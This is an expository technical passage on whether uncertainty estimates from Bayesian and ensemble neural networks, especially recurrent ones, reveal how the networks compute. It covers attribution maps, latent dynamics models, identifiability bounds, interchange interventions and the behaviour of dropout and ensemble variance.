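Drawing more networks shrinks only the second term. A version of the bound for the whole average map replaces $2/\delta$ with $2N/\delta$, where $N$ is the number of points in the map. For a signal of 640 points and scores between 0 and 1, the second term is then about 0.23 with 100 networks and 0.50 with 20, at 95% confidence. With five networks, the size of Chen and colleagues' ensemble, it exceeds 1, the largest possible error, so the bound guarantees nothing. The actual error is usually much smaller than these worst-case figures.

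The first term is the more serious problem because computing it requires a reference distribution that is normally unavailable. The term could well be large, since Pituk and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Actually Behave like Bayesian Models?* that common approximations lack the coherence expected of Bayesian methods.

### What a wide spread can mean

The spread of the maps can come from the attribution method as well as from the networks. LIME, for example, gives slightly different scores each time it runs on the same network, because it tries different random variations of the input. If $\xi$ stands for this randomness, the variance of the score at position $n$ splits into two parts:

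$$\operatorname{Var}(R[n]) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\omega\left(\mathbb{E}_\xi[R[n] \mid \omega]\right)}_{\text{differences between networks}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\omega\left[\operatorname{Var}_\xi(R[n] \mid \omega)\right]}_{\text{noise in the method}}$$

Running LIME several times on each network can separate the differences between networks from the variation caused by LIME's own randomness. Chen and colleagues ran it once per network, so their experiment gives only the two combined. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) treats a wide interval around an attribution simply as a sign of a poor estimate. Choosing the random variations better can narrow that interval.

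Methods without internal randomness can also give very different results after small changes to the input. Chen and colleagues added noise with a thousandth of the signal's power to their voltage recordings. For the seven types of disturbance that are hardest to locate, the average occlusion maps from before and after the noise was added had a correlation of only 0.29. The networks were the same in both cases, so maps can differ greatly even when the network doesn't change, though the noise may also have changed some predictions.

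Rescaling can also exaggerate the differences. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi rescale every map to run from 0 to 1. If covering part of the signal lowers one network's confidence from 0.999 to 0.998 and another's from 0.999 to 0.2, the two maps can look equally vivid. In their example, three sampled networks all correctly identify a signal with both a voltage sag and a flicker, but their maps differ on whether the sag, the flicker or both drive the decision. The networks may be using three strategies, or they may differ only slightly and each be able to identify the signal from either clue alone.

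A deletion test could distinguish these possibilities. If one cluster of networks relies on the sag and another on the flicker, removing the sag should harm the first cluster's predictions more than the second's, and removing the flicker should do the reverse. Bykov and colleagues did not use deletion tests because the tests are designed for a single explanation and are hard to apply to a distribution. This objection is reasonable for a union map, which need not match any one network's map. But each sampled network has its own map, so researchers can test the clusters one network at a time.

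### What a narrow spread can mean

When all the maps agree, there may be only one good strategy, or the sampling may have stayed close to one solution. The Laplace approximation and dropout start from a single trained network. An ensemble trains each network from different random weights, so it can reach solutions that the other two methods miss.

Chen and colleagues measured the overlap between the highlighted part of the signal and the true disturbance, where 1 is perfect. On the seven harder types of disturbance, the overlap was 0.257 for one ordinary network and 0.299 for the ensemble's average map. It was 0.257 with the Laplace approximation and 0.252 with dropout, so neither method meaningfully improved it. The ensemble increased the overlap for five types and reduced it for the other two.

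The width of the Laplace posterior also depended partly on tuning. Chen and colleagues multiplied the estimated curvature of the training loss by 17.5 billion, a factor chosen so that the sampled networks' confidence matched their accuracy on validation data. A larger factor keeps the sampled weights closer to those of the trained network and would normally make the maps more alike. The tuning used only predictions, and two posteriors that fit the predictions equally well could give quite different spreads of explanations.

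Chen and colleagues also checked whether bands built from 20 maps contained the right share of new maps. For dropout bands with a nominal 90% level, the share was 82.1%, the value expected with so few maps. But the new maps came from the same dropout network, so a method that misses a whole family of solutions could still pass this test.

### Running the attribution back through time

Bykov and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Chen, Yu and Muttaqi all used feedforward networks. These networks process a whole image or signal at once and have no hidden state to carry forward. In a recurrent network, the gradient for an early input has to pass back through every later step:

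$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial h_T}\,\frac{\partial h_T}{\partial h_{T-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t}\,\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}$$

Here $T$ is the last step, and for an LSTM $h$ includes the cell state. Because a sampled network uses the same weights at every step, a small difference in weights can affect every factor in the same direction. Suppose each step multiplies the gradient by 0.95 in one network and by 0.90 in another. After 50 steps, 7.7% of the gradient is left in the first and 0.5% in the second, a 15-fold difference. Both networks may still use the same strategy, with slightly different rates of forgetting.

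The choice of scale therefore matters even more than it does for a voltage signal. On the original scale, both scores for the early input are close to zero, so the input seems unimportant and the networks seem to agree. But the difference between the scores is very large relative to their average, so on a relative scale the networks seem to disagree.

A map describes one sampled network only if the weights stay fixed for the whole sequence. BARNN draws new weights at every step, so each of its maps would describe a succession of networks, and a cluster of maps could not represent the strategies of particular networks. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which produced the digit results, also needs an extra rule for gated recurrent networks to divide relevance between a gate and the value it multiplies.

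Even perfect agreement between networks would leave part of their recurrent calculation unexplained. When two LSTMs generate the closing 1 in C1CCCCC1, attributions for both may point to the opening 1. Yet one LSTM could use a single unit to store the information that the ring is open, while the other spreads it over hundreds. To compare how they store it, we need to know how their hidden states change from step to step.

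### A posterior over the rule of motion

Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, come closer to measuring uncertainty about a mechanism itself. They model recordings of brain activity by assuming that a few hidden quantities drive all the neurons:

$$dx = f(x)\,dt + \Sigma^{1/2}\,dw, \qquad \mathbb{E}[y(t)] = g(Cx(t) + d)$$

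The vector $x$ is the latent state, usually a point in a plane. The function $f$, the rule of motion, gives the state's direction and speed at every point, and $dw$ adds random jitter. The second equation turns the state into the expected activity $y$ of each neuron.

Nobody knows $f$, so Hu and colleagues give it a Gaussian process prior, a probability distribution over whole functions. A formula called the kernel determines how much the motion at one point reveals about the motion at another. Theirs is

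$$\kappa(x, x') = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \left[(x-c_j)^\top M (x'-c_j) + \sigma_0^2\right] \pi_j(x)\,\pi_j(x')$$

The part in brackets favors linear rules, which are easy to analyze. The weight $\pi_j(x)$ is the degree to which point $x$ belongs to region $j$. The prior therefore favors a different linear rule in each region, with smooth transitions between them. An older model, the recurrent switching linear dynamical system, switches abruptly between rules, and researchers usually fit it without measuring uncertainty about the rules.

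After fitting the model, Hu and colleagues have a mean and a variance for the motion at every point in the latent space. They use these to look for fixed points, where the motion is zero and the state stays put apart from noise. Fixed points can serve as memory. A row of them, called a line attractor, can store a quantity such as the intensity of an emotion, because the state remains wherever an input has pushed it. The probability that a point is fixed, or at least very slow, is

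$$\prod_{k} P\left(|f_k(x)| < \epsilon\right)$$

where $f_k$ is the motion along dimension $k$ and $\epsilon$ is a small threshold. Take a point in a plane where the best estimate of the motion is zero in both directions, and let $\epsilon$ be 0.1. If the standard deviation of each estimate is 0.1, the probability is 47%. If it is 1, the probability is 0.6%. A low probability can thus mean that the state moves away from the point, or that the data reveal little about what happens there.

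Hu and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with a known rule. The state rotated clockwise on one side of a line and counterclockwise on the other, and 50 simulated neurons fired according to the state in 30 trials of 2.5 seconds each. The method recovered both rotations and the boundary, and the points with a high probability of being fixed largely overlapped with the true fixed points. The older switching model was less accurate and tended to flip back and forth between its two rules near the boundary.

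Hu and colleagues also tried a Gaussian process with a standard, more flexible kernel. It produced an extra fixed point that the true system did not have, in an area the true states never visited. The data were the same, so the difference came from the prior. They had also helped the successful version by setting the number of regions to two.

The first real recording came from 104 neurons in the hypothalamus of a mouse that met two intruders in succession. Earlier researchers had used the older model to argue that these neurons form an approximate line attractor for an aggressive state. Hu and colleagues computed the probability of slow motion on an 80-by-80 grid and found a band of high probability in the same place. The earlier finding could have been an artifact of the older model's abrupt switches, so the new result is useful support, but it comes from the same recording. In simulations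 of the recorded activity, all the models did about equally well for the first 500 steps, or 33 seconds. After that, the new model did better than the older one and slightly worse than the one with the standard kernel.

The second recording came from 58 neurons in the parietal cortex of monkeys judging which way a cloud of dots was moving. The latent states separated according to the strength of the dots' motion and the monkey's choice. The model's uncertainty about how the latent state changes over time was appropriately low where the recorded activity had passed and high elsewhere.

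The method is difficult to use with more than three latent dimensions, and Hu and colleagues warn that its approximation tends to underestimate the variance. They chose the number of dimensions and regions in advance, so the posterior includes no uncertainty about either.

The weights of an artificial recurrent network determine its rule of motion exactly, so nobody needs to infer it from recordings. Fixed points are the hidden states that the update leaves unchanged while the input is constant, and one can search for them. Hu and colleagues' posterior, by contrast, describes what an observer with limited data doesn't know about a brain.

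A comparable analysis of a Bayesian recurrent network would sample networks, find the fixed points of each, and count how many networks have, say, a line attractor. This would measure how much the networks differ in the way they store information, which attributions to inputs can't do. Since separately trained networks can arrange their units differently, the analysis would have to compare the number and type of fixed points rather than their coordinates.

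## The case that uncertainty leaves the mechanism open

Counting line attractors requires access to the hidden state of every sampled network. Most people who use a Bayesian recurrent network see only its output, such as a forecast with a variance, and skeptics can argue that no output identifies the mechanism. The predictive distribution determines the entropy and the variance, and calibration depends only on that distribution and the actual outcomes. If two networks with different mechanisms have the same predictive distribution for every possible input, all three measures will match, however much data we collect.

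It is easy to construct such a pair. Whether training produces anything like it is an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

### Two networks with the same predictions

Suppose a network receives a series of clicks, adds 1 for each click on the right, subtracts 1 for each click on the left, and outputs the total, $s$. Network A holds $s$ in one unit. The readout weight that turns this unit's value into the output is Gaussian, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04. Network B holds $s/2$ in each of two units, and has two independent Gaussian readout weights, each with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.08. The predictions are

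$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & \text{mean } s, && \text{variance } 0.04\,s^2 \\
\text{B:}\quad & \text{mean } \tfrac{s}{2} + \tfrac{s}{2} = s, && \text{variance } \left(\tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2 (0.08 + 0.08) = 0.04\,s^2
\end{aligned}
$$

After five clicks on the right and two on the left, both networks predict a mean of 3 with a variance of 0.36. If we remove one unit, A outputs 0, while B outputs a mean of 1.5 with a variance of 0.18.

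A and B share more than a predictive distribution. A sampled version of A multiplies $s$ by a random weight, and a sampled version of B multiplies $s$ by the average of two random weights. That average also has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.04, so the two collections of sampled networks contain the same functions in the same proportions. Splitting the uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts doesn't distinguish A from B, because it is all epistemic in both. Attributions that depend only on how the output responds to the inputs, such as gradients and occlusion, don't distinguish them either, because both networks would give the same distribution of maps.

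A and B have the same mechanism in the sense that both add up the clicks and read off the total. But a mechanism also includes which units carry which information, and A and B differ in this. The difference matters in practice because damage to one unit eliminates A's output but only halves B's.

### A loop and a chain

*The price of knowing how a network computes* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs a pair that differs more fundamentally. One is a recurrent network of four on-off units. Each unit reads the other three and should turn on if an odd number of them are on, but the units are noisy and get this right only 78%, 80%, 83% and 85% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads it again two steps later.

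The other system is a chain with no feedback. Its first unit is a coin flip at every step, and each later unit copies the one before it, correctly 69.7% of the time. The experimenter sets unit 1 and reads unit 3 two steps later.

These have the same input-output behavior for a neat reason. In the recurrent network, units 2, 3 and 4 each combine the starting value of unit 1 with those of two other units, and unit 1 then combines their results. Over the two steps, the starting value of unit 1 enters three times and every other starting value enters twice. Values that enter twice cancel when we only care about odd and even, so without noise the network would return its input. To include the noise, take a unit that is right with probability $p$ and call $2p - 1$ its fidelity. Fidelities multiply along the way:

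$$0.56 \times 0.60 \times 0.66 \times 0.70 \;\approx\; 0.155 \;\approx\; 0.394 \times 0.394$$

The recurrent network on the left side and the chain on the right side both return the input correctly about 57.8% of the time. He and his colleagues prove that, for any single response time, every recurrent network has a feedforward counterpart like this.

Recording interior units quickly distinguishes the two systems. If the recurrent network is the true system, recording one interior unit with a sensor that is wrong 10% of the time gives odds of 20 to 1 in the network's favor after about 17 trials. Recording all four units reaches the same odds after about four trials. The inputs and outputs provide no evidence for either system, even after a million trials.

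However, the twins match only at the chosen response time. By the same arithmetic, the recurrent network's output still carries a faint trace of its input after four steps and is right 51.2% of the time, while the chain's accuracy has fallen to 50%. An observer who waited could therefore tell them apart from the output alone, although reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take roughly 10,000 trials even with a perfect sensor.

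Internal recordings can also be ambiguous. If two units of such a network go unrecorded, the recordings of the others depend only on the product of the unrecorded units' fidelities. Fidelities of 0.8 and 0.4 therefore cannot be distinguished from 0.64 and 0.5, however long the recording lasts. Setting one of the unrecorded units to a chosen value removes the ambiguity.

### Information distance

He and colleagues derive a general rule for when an experiment can establish a claim about a mechanism. An experiment offers a set of actions, such as setting a certain unit and recording another. If the mechanism is $\theta$, action $a$ produces results with the distribution $P_\theta^a$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all mechanisms for which the claim is false, and let $w_a$ be the share of trials spent on action $a$. The information distance is

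$$D^*(\theta) = \max_{w}\ \inf_{\theta' \in \mathcal{H}}\ \sum_a w_a\, \mathrm{KL}\left(P_\theta^a \,\|\, P_{\theta'}^a\right)$$

The divergence in the sum is the average evidence that one trial provides against $\theta'$ when $\theta$ is true. The formula gives the division of trials that best distinguishes the real mechanism from whichever false one is hardest to tell from it.

A certificate is a rule for stopping the experiment and asserting the claim, with a probability of at most $\alpha$ of asserting it wrongly, whatever the mechanism. He and colleagues prove that a certificate sure to assert a true claim eventually needs on average at least

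$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*(\theta)}$$

trials. If the distance is zero, the certificate will assert a true claim no more often than it is allowed to assert a false one.

The claim that removing one unit silences the click-counting network is true of A but false of B. Because the two networks produce the same outputs, the information distance is zero if the experiment only presents clicks and measures the output, even if it measures the output variance to ten decimal places. If the experiment also removes a unit, a single trial is enough to tell them apart.

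### Thirty networks that track parity

The pairs above are constructions. To see what training produces, He and colleagues trained 30 gated recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to process six binary digits in sequence and output after each one whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy.

They then used interchange interventions to find the units that carry the running answer. An interchange intervention runs a network on two inputs and copies the values of some units from one run (the donor) into the other (the base). Suppose the first three digits are 110 in the base run and 100 in the donor run, and the last three are 010. Without the copying, the base input contains three 1s and the network's final answer is "odd". If the copied units carry the running answer, the final answer should become "even", because the donor's first three digits and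 the last three contain two 1s in total.

For every set of units, He and colleagues calculated the success rate over all 512 combinations of three-digit strings. Copying nothing already succeeds about half the time, since the two runs often agree on odd or even. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't determine how many units carry the answer. It is weaker evidence about uncertainty, because networks with the same accuracy may differ in confidence, and He and colleagues didn't match them on that. The sizes also depend on the 90% cutoff. Mixing values from two runs can create a hidden state that no real sequence would produce, so a failed swap doesn't prove that the units lack the information.

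The size of the smallest sufficient set can also change during training. In one network, it shrank from four units to three between two saved copies, while accuracy rose from 63 of 64 sequences to all 64.

The result extends beyond small networks. He and colleagues also examined ten training runs of a non-recurrent language model that differed only in their random seed. The models were 91% to 99% accurate at completing a sentence with the right name. In two runs, one attention head, a component that moves information between words, was enough to carry the answer. Four runs needed two heads, three runs needed three, and in the last run the smallest set the search found had five.

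### The cost of certifying a circuit

Nobody can calculate exact success rates for a large network, so researchers estimate them from a limited number of interventions. The information distance gives the minimum number they need. The table shows how many interventions it takes to establish, at an error rate of 5%, that a set of units succeeds more than 90% of the time.

| True success rate of the set | Information distance per trial | Minimum average number of trials |
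|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.071 | 42 |
| 93% | 0.0055 | 540 |
| 91% | 0.00057 | 5,200 |

All three sets are sufficient, but certifying the last takes more than 100 times as much work as certifying the first. Near the cutoff, the work grows with the inverse square of the distance to it. He and colleagues confirmed this in a recurrent network by testing the best set at 13 distances from the cutoff, from 4 percentage points down to a thousandth of a point. Certification took at most 19 times the theoretical minimum amount of work.

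The usual shortcut is to test every set a few times and trust the estimates. These networks have 41 sets of one to three units, so a few are likely to look better than they are. He and colleagues set up six cases in which no set passed the cutoff and tested each set 32 times. The shortcut wrongly found a sufficient set at least 87% of the time, and their certificate did so at most 1.4% of the time.

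A single working set of three units is enough to show that three can suffice, but to show that no smaller set does, we have to rule out all 21 sets of one or two units.

### Different solutions to the same task

Researchers who train recurrent networks as models of the brain have studied this kind of variety for years. In *Graceful degradation of recurrent neural networks*, Jarne and Laje (2019) found that small networks trained on the same task, such as storing one bit, could develop different dynamics.

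In *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021) trained 10,000 two-unit networks to start in one state and arrive at another at time 10. The networks are all in the right place at time 10, but they behave differently. Some settle near the target and stay there, others reach it on a loop and keep circling, and still others pass through it once and fade to zero.

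In a harder task, a network receives a "ready" pulse and then a "set" pulse, and has to produce a "go" pulse after the same interval. Turner and colleagues trained 400 networks on intervals of 20 to 50 steps, and four types of solution accounted for 93% of them. In one example, the hidden state follows the same path during both intervals, and the "set" pulse sends it back to an earlier point on the path. If the "set" pulse comes too late, this network produces "go" before "set" arrives. Another network uses a different region of its state space for each interval, and its state loops until the "set" pulse arrives.

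The differences show up in the output when the interval is longer than those in training, which limits the skeptical argument. An ensemble that mixed these solutions should have low epistemic uncertainty at 30 steps and high uncertainty at 80, so the uncertainty would be a useful sign that the networks work differently. It would not show that one reuses a path and another runs in a loop. Turner and colleagues could partly predict the type of solution from the networks' activity during trials with ordinary intervals, but they needed access to the hidden state.

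Architecture also affects which solutions appear. The most common solution in a popular kind of gated network did not occur in any of the 400 ungated networks.

A single network can combine several mechanisms. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026) trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms, the slowest at 4 to 7 cycles per second and the fastest at 30 to 50. The output was the average of all the units. Some switches brought in a different group of units, while others shifted the average activity of the whole network, which changed how fast it oscillated. In others, the units kept oscillating but changed their timing relative to each other, so that some rhythms canceled out in the average. The mechanism behind a given switch varied from one training run to the next. The slowest rhythm had its own group of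 units in all 20 runs, so that finding would generalize from a single run, but other findings might not.

### What makes networks more alike

Trained networks vary much more on some tasks than on others. In context-dependent integration, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must add up only the signal that the cue selects. Turner and colleagues found that networks trained on this task differed only in degree.

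In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) found the same result in all 40 networks they trained, using ten random seeds at each of four scales for the initial weights. Each network stored the running total on a line of nearly fixed points, with a separate line for each cue.

This agreement could mean that the task has only one good solution, so Qian and Pehlevan looked for others. They trained a new network with a penalty if its activity could be used to predict an earlier network's activity. The penalty excluded activity that drives the output, since that has to be similar if both networks perform well. The new network solved the task with oscillations and didn't use a line of fixed points to store the total. On a task that requires remembering three bits, the same method produced networks that held the bits without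 stable fixed points. In some difficult conditions, the alternative solutions performed better than the usual ones.

The 40 networks therefore agreed because of how training works, not because the task required it. An exact posterior would normally give the oscillating solution some probability, but the ensembles used in some Bayesian methods contain only the solutions that training tends to find. Agreement within an ensemble is good evidence about what training produces, but only weak evidence that no other mechanism would work.

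The most systematic study of what affects how much trained networks differ is by Huang and Rajan's team. They trained 3,400 ungated networks on four tasks, stopping all the networks on a given task at a similar error. They then compared how the hidden states moved over time, how far apart the weights were after matching the units as well as possible, and how much performance varied when sequences or delays were twice as long as in training.

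| Change | Hidden-state dynamics | Weights | Performance on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| More feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty for dense or high-rank weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the degree to which training reshapes a network's internal signals instead of relying on the random ones it started with. The result for larger networks holds only when feature learning is kept constant, because larger networks normally do less of it, which can make their dynamics less alike.

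The first two rows show why uncertainty about the weights shouldn't be treated as uncertainty about the mechanism. On harder tasks, the weights of different networks moved further apart while their dynamics became more similar, so a wide spread of weights is compatible with a nearly uniform mechanism. The second row also shows that more uniform dynamics don't guarantee more uniform behavior. Huang and Rajan's team suspect that strong feature learning makes networks overfit the training sequences.

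In a summary of the work, Huang and Rajan advise researchers looking for a shared mechanism to use larger networks, penalties on the weights or harder tasks. The advice is sensible, but these changes make the solutions more alike without showing that no other solution is possible. The penalty in sparse variational dropout also removes weights and may make solutions more alike too, but the study tested only two other penalties.

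### Variances from inside the network

The skeptical argument covers anything that can be derived from the outputs. The variance of a weight, gate or channel inside the network cannot be derived from them, so it can provide new evidence, as the learned noise in disentangled networks does. In the click example, the readout weights have a variance of 0.04 in network A and 0.08 in network B, which is enough to tell the networks apart.

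But networks with the same mechanism can differ in variance. A network C could hold $2s$ in one unit and have a readout weight with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.01. It would make the same predictions as A, and removing its unit would also give 0. Its mechanism is the same as A's on a different scale, but its weight has a quarter of the variance. Dividing the mean by the standard deviation fixes this particular problem, since the ratio is 5 in both A and C and about 3.5 in B.

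A harder problem is that a part can be precise without affecting the output. Suppose we give network A a second unit that holds an exact copy of $s$ but has no connection to the output. A researcher who measured the noise in the hidden state would find that the copy carries the total perfectly, but removing the copy would not change the output.

Something similar can happen in networks optimized for efficiency. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied linear networks that receive a number as a brief pulse and have to output it after a delay. They varied the relative penalties on large weights and large activity. When large weights are heavily penalized, the best network holds the number in one persistent pattern of activity. When large activity is heavily penalized, it is better to keep the activity very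 low during the delay, pass the number through a series of patterns, and amplify it just before the answer is due.

Let $x(t)$ be the activity when the number is 1, and let $q(t)$ be the sensitivity of the final output to a small change in each element of that activity. If the network outputs the right answer, then at every moment of the delay

$$q(t)^\top x(t) = 1$$

because the later steps have to turn whatever activity is present into an output of 1. If the activity has a size of only 0.01 halfway through the delay, the sensitivity must be at least 100. Quiet activity can therefore have a large influence.

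Qian and Pehlevan perturbed each pattern of activity to see how much the output changed. In the networks with low activity, the patterns with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence. They also trained nonlinear networks to reproduce a signal recorded from the motor cortex of mice choosing between left and right. When training penalized activity relatively heavily, perturbing patterns outside the main task-related ones could flip the network's choice. Both results concern variance in activity over time and across trials, not variance in a posterior, so they don't test a Bayesian method directly. But they show why a researcher can't identify the influential parts of a network by how much they vary.

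The same equation implies that even a small amount of noise strongly affects networks with very low activity. When Qian and Pehlevan penalized this sensitivity, the best networks stayed more active during the delay. Training a network with learned noise could likewise change which mechanism it learns.

An intervention can connect an internal variance to the decision. The parity networks would suit this because six units form only 63 possible sets, and the success rate of each can be computed exactly. Researchers could train one with learned noise on every unit, use the noise levels to predict which two or three units carry the running answer, and then perform the swaps. If the quietest units passed the test and equally large sets of noisier units failed, the variances would have correctly indicated which units carry the answer.

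## Does the variance measure what it is taken to measure?

Variances can help identify important units or inputs only if they reflect something about the network and its data. Engineers often assume they do. Sapkota and colleagues expect the spread across dropout masks to shrink as their LSTM gets more data and training, and *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems* (2026) treats the same procedure as sampling from a posterior over functions. *Bayesian LSTMs in medicine* (2017) suggests that this kind of uncertainty could also help researchers understand how LSTMs work.

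But the researcher chooses the dropout rate, the masks and the size of the network, and all of these affect the variance.

### The dropout rate and the mask

Dropout usually scales up the units that stay on, which keeps the average signal the same. If a unit contributes $c$ to the output and the dropout rate is $p$, its contribution becomes $c/(1-p)$ with probability $1-p$ and zero otherwise. The variance is

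$$(1-p)\left(\frac{c}{1-p}\right)^2 - c^2 = c^2\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

At a rate of 0.1 this is $0.11c^2$, and at 0.5 it is $c^2$, or nine times as much for the same contribution. (Without the scaling, the formula is $p(1-p)c^2$, as for the weights in Gal and Ghahramani's mixture.)

In a recurrent network, the masks matter as well. Suppose unit A adds $c$ to a running total at each of ten steps, while unit B alternates between adding $3c$ and subtracting $3c$. If $v$ is the variance of a single contribution of $c$, the totals have these variances:

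| | New mask at every step | One mask for the whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unit A | $10v$ | $100v$ |
| Unit B | $90v$ | $0$ |

With a new mask at every step, the ten variances add up. With one mask for the whole sequence, unit A's ten contributions are all kept or all dropped together. They act as a single contribution of $10c$, so the variance is 100 times as large as for one step. Unit B's contributions cancel whether the unit is on or off, so its variance is zero. An uncertainty map of the same network would therefore highlight B if the mask changes at every step and A if it stays fixed.

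Accuracy doesn't show which kind of mask is right. Gal and Ghahramani derived the single mask from their theory, but Melis and colleagues showed that the theory works almost as well with new masks. In *Bayesian LSTMs in medicine*, a single mask gave higher accuracy on heartbeat recordings but lower accuracy on handwritten digits.

A researcher can even change the dropout rate after training. Melis and colleagues multiplied a trained language model's dropout rates by factors between 0 and 1, leaving the weights unchanged. The average loss on the training text was 2.878 at the full rates, 2.777 at half and 2.731 with dropout off. A researcher can therefore choose almost any variance from zero upward, and the model fits the training data best when the variance is zero.

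Fang, Shen and Kifer (2019), in *Evaluating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties of time series deep learning models*, use the dropout rate to calibrate their model's uncertainty. They trained an LSTM on a year of satellite measurements to predict soil moisture across the continental United States. They then looked for the rate at which the model's uncertainty matched the size of its errors in the second year, and settled on 0.6. This is a sensible way to get useful error bars, but the size of the variance then comes partly from the second year's errors. The rate also controls how strongly dropout regularizes training, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, and the best rate for accuracy may not give the best uncertainty estimates.

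### Does more data reduce the variance?

An older complaint about dropout is that its posterior does not concentrate as data accumulate. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) gives a short proof of this. Dropout training minimizes an average loss. If every observation occurs 1,000 times instead of once, the average doesn't change, so the best weights and the spread across masks don't change either. Under Bayes' rule, though, 1,000 measurements that agree are much stronger evidence than one.

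Osband and colleagues concede that the example is somewhat contrived. The proof also keeps the penalty on large weights fixed relative to the loss, whereas in variational inference the penalty counts for less as data accumulate. This difference does little to justify a fixed dropout rate, though, because a lighter penalty normally allows larger weights, which increase the dropout variance.

One reply is to learn the rate. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that a fixed rate is a problem, since the only way to reduce epistemic uncertainty is then to shrink the weights, which makes it harder to fit the data. They give each layer its own rate and include in the training loss the term

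$$-\frac{K}{N}\,H(p)$$

where $K$ is the number of units that dropout acts on, $N$ is the number of observations and $H(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. This term pulls the rate toward 0.5. As $N$ grows it loses influence, and the prediction error pushes the rate down. (To adjust the rate by gradient descent, they replace the on-off masks with a smooth approximation.)

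They tested this on points scattered around a straight line with a known amount of noise. As the data grew from 10 points to 10,000, epistemic uncertainty fell and the aleatoric estimate approached the true noise level. The learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4. The reply succeeds in that the rate now responds to data.

By the formula above, however, the drop in the rates reduces the variance of a given contribution only by a factor of between 1.5 and 4, while the variance of an exact posterior for the slope and intercept would fall about a thousandfold. Training also adjusts the weights, so the total epistemic uncertainty can fall more than it would from the drop in the rates alone. The rate also depends on the network's size, because a wider layer has a larger $K$ and gets more noise from the same data. Osband and colleagues note that learning the rate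 does not guarantee how fast the approximation improves or how close it is to exact inference.

*Learnable Bernoulli Dropout for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2020) suggests that learned rates can also help identify which features a network can do without. A single rate for a whole layer can't do that. On a set of standard prediction tasks, Gal and colleagues found that the input layer's rate always fell to almost zero, which suggests that noise in the inputs as a group harms the predictions but doesn't show which inputs matter.

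A learned coefficient does not always solve the problem. In BARNN, the recurrent method of Coscia and colleagues, the coefficient scales each weight's mean and noise together, so more data cannot make a weight more precise relative to its size. The output can still become more precise if the errors of many weights average out.

### Larger networks that disagree less

Ensembles don't have a dropout rate, but their variance has other problems. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, started from the usual expectations that epistemic uncertainty falls with more data, rises with more parameters and is higher for unfamiliar inputs. They trained image classifiers of many sizes on different amounts of data, and measured epistemic uncertainty with ensembles of ten networks and with dropout at a rate of 0.5.

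On handwritten digits, epistemic uncertainty fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks got larger. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, it did not change consistently with either the amount of data or the size of the network. Fellaji and Pennerath found a dip in uncertainty, which they call the hole, for large networks with little training data, which should have been the most uncertain. In a separate test with ten convolutional networks, uncertainty rose with the amount of data up to about a thousand images, then began to fall. With very few images, it was about the same for right and wrong answers.

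The expectation about parameters is debatable, because more weights don't necessarily mean a wider range of functions, as the two click-counting networks in the previous section show. The results for small datasets are harder to dismiss. They may arise partly because mutual information measures only disagreement. If every network gives each of the ten categories a probability of 10%, the mutual information is zero, even though none of the networks has learned anything.

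The hole also has practical consequences. When Fellaji and Pennerath used epistemic uncertainty to tell CIFAR-10 photographs from pictures of house numbers, large networks with little data did worse than chance, as did small networks with a lot of data. They could not explain why the small networks failed.

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers an explanation for the drop in larger networks. The average forecast of 64 independent networks has 1/64 of the variance of a single network's forecast. If we build ten such groups, their averages will nearly agree, however much the networks within each group disagree. Kirsch showed this with 24 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Treating them as 24 separate predictors gave the most epistemic uncertainty about images of house numbers, and sorting the same networks into two groups of 12 gave the least. The uncertainty remained as disagreement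 within the groups, which comparing the group averages does not measure.

Kirsch hypothesizes that a wide network acts as an implicit ensemble, averaging over many internal parts. To test this, he searched one wide network trained on digits for ten smaller networks, by learning which rows and columns of its weight matrices to keep. The smaller networks disagreed with one another nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the original width. The result fits the hypothesis, but Kirsch says it doesn't prove that implicit ensembling is the cause. The search also rewarded selections that differed from one another, so some of the disagreement may come from the search itself.

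If the same thing happens in LSTMs, low output variance would be poor evidence that the network computes its answer in a single way, since its parts could give different results and still produce a stable average.

### Separating the two kinds of uncertainty

Uncertainty maps are often labeled "epistemic", for gaps in the training data, or "aleatoric", for noise. The formulas that split the total are exact, but in practice the two parts can be almost interchangeable. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. For each of the 12 methods that produce a distribution that can be split by entropy, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. At 0.99, the two estimates rank the images in almost exactly the same order, so separate labels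 add almost no information.

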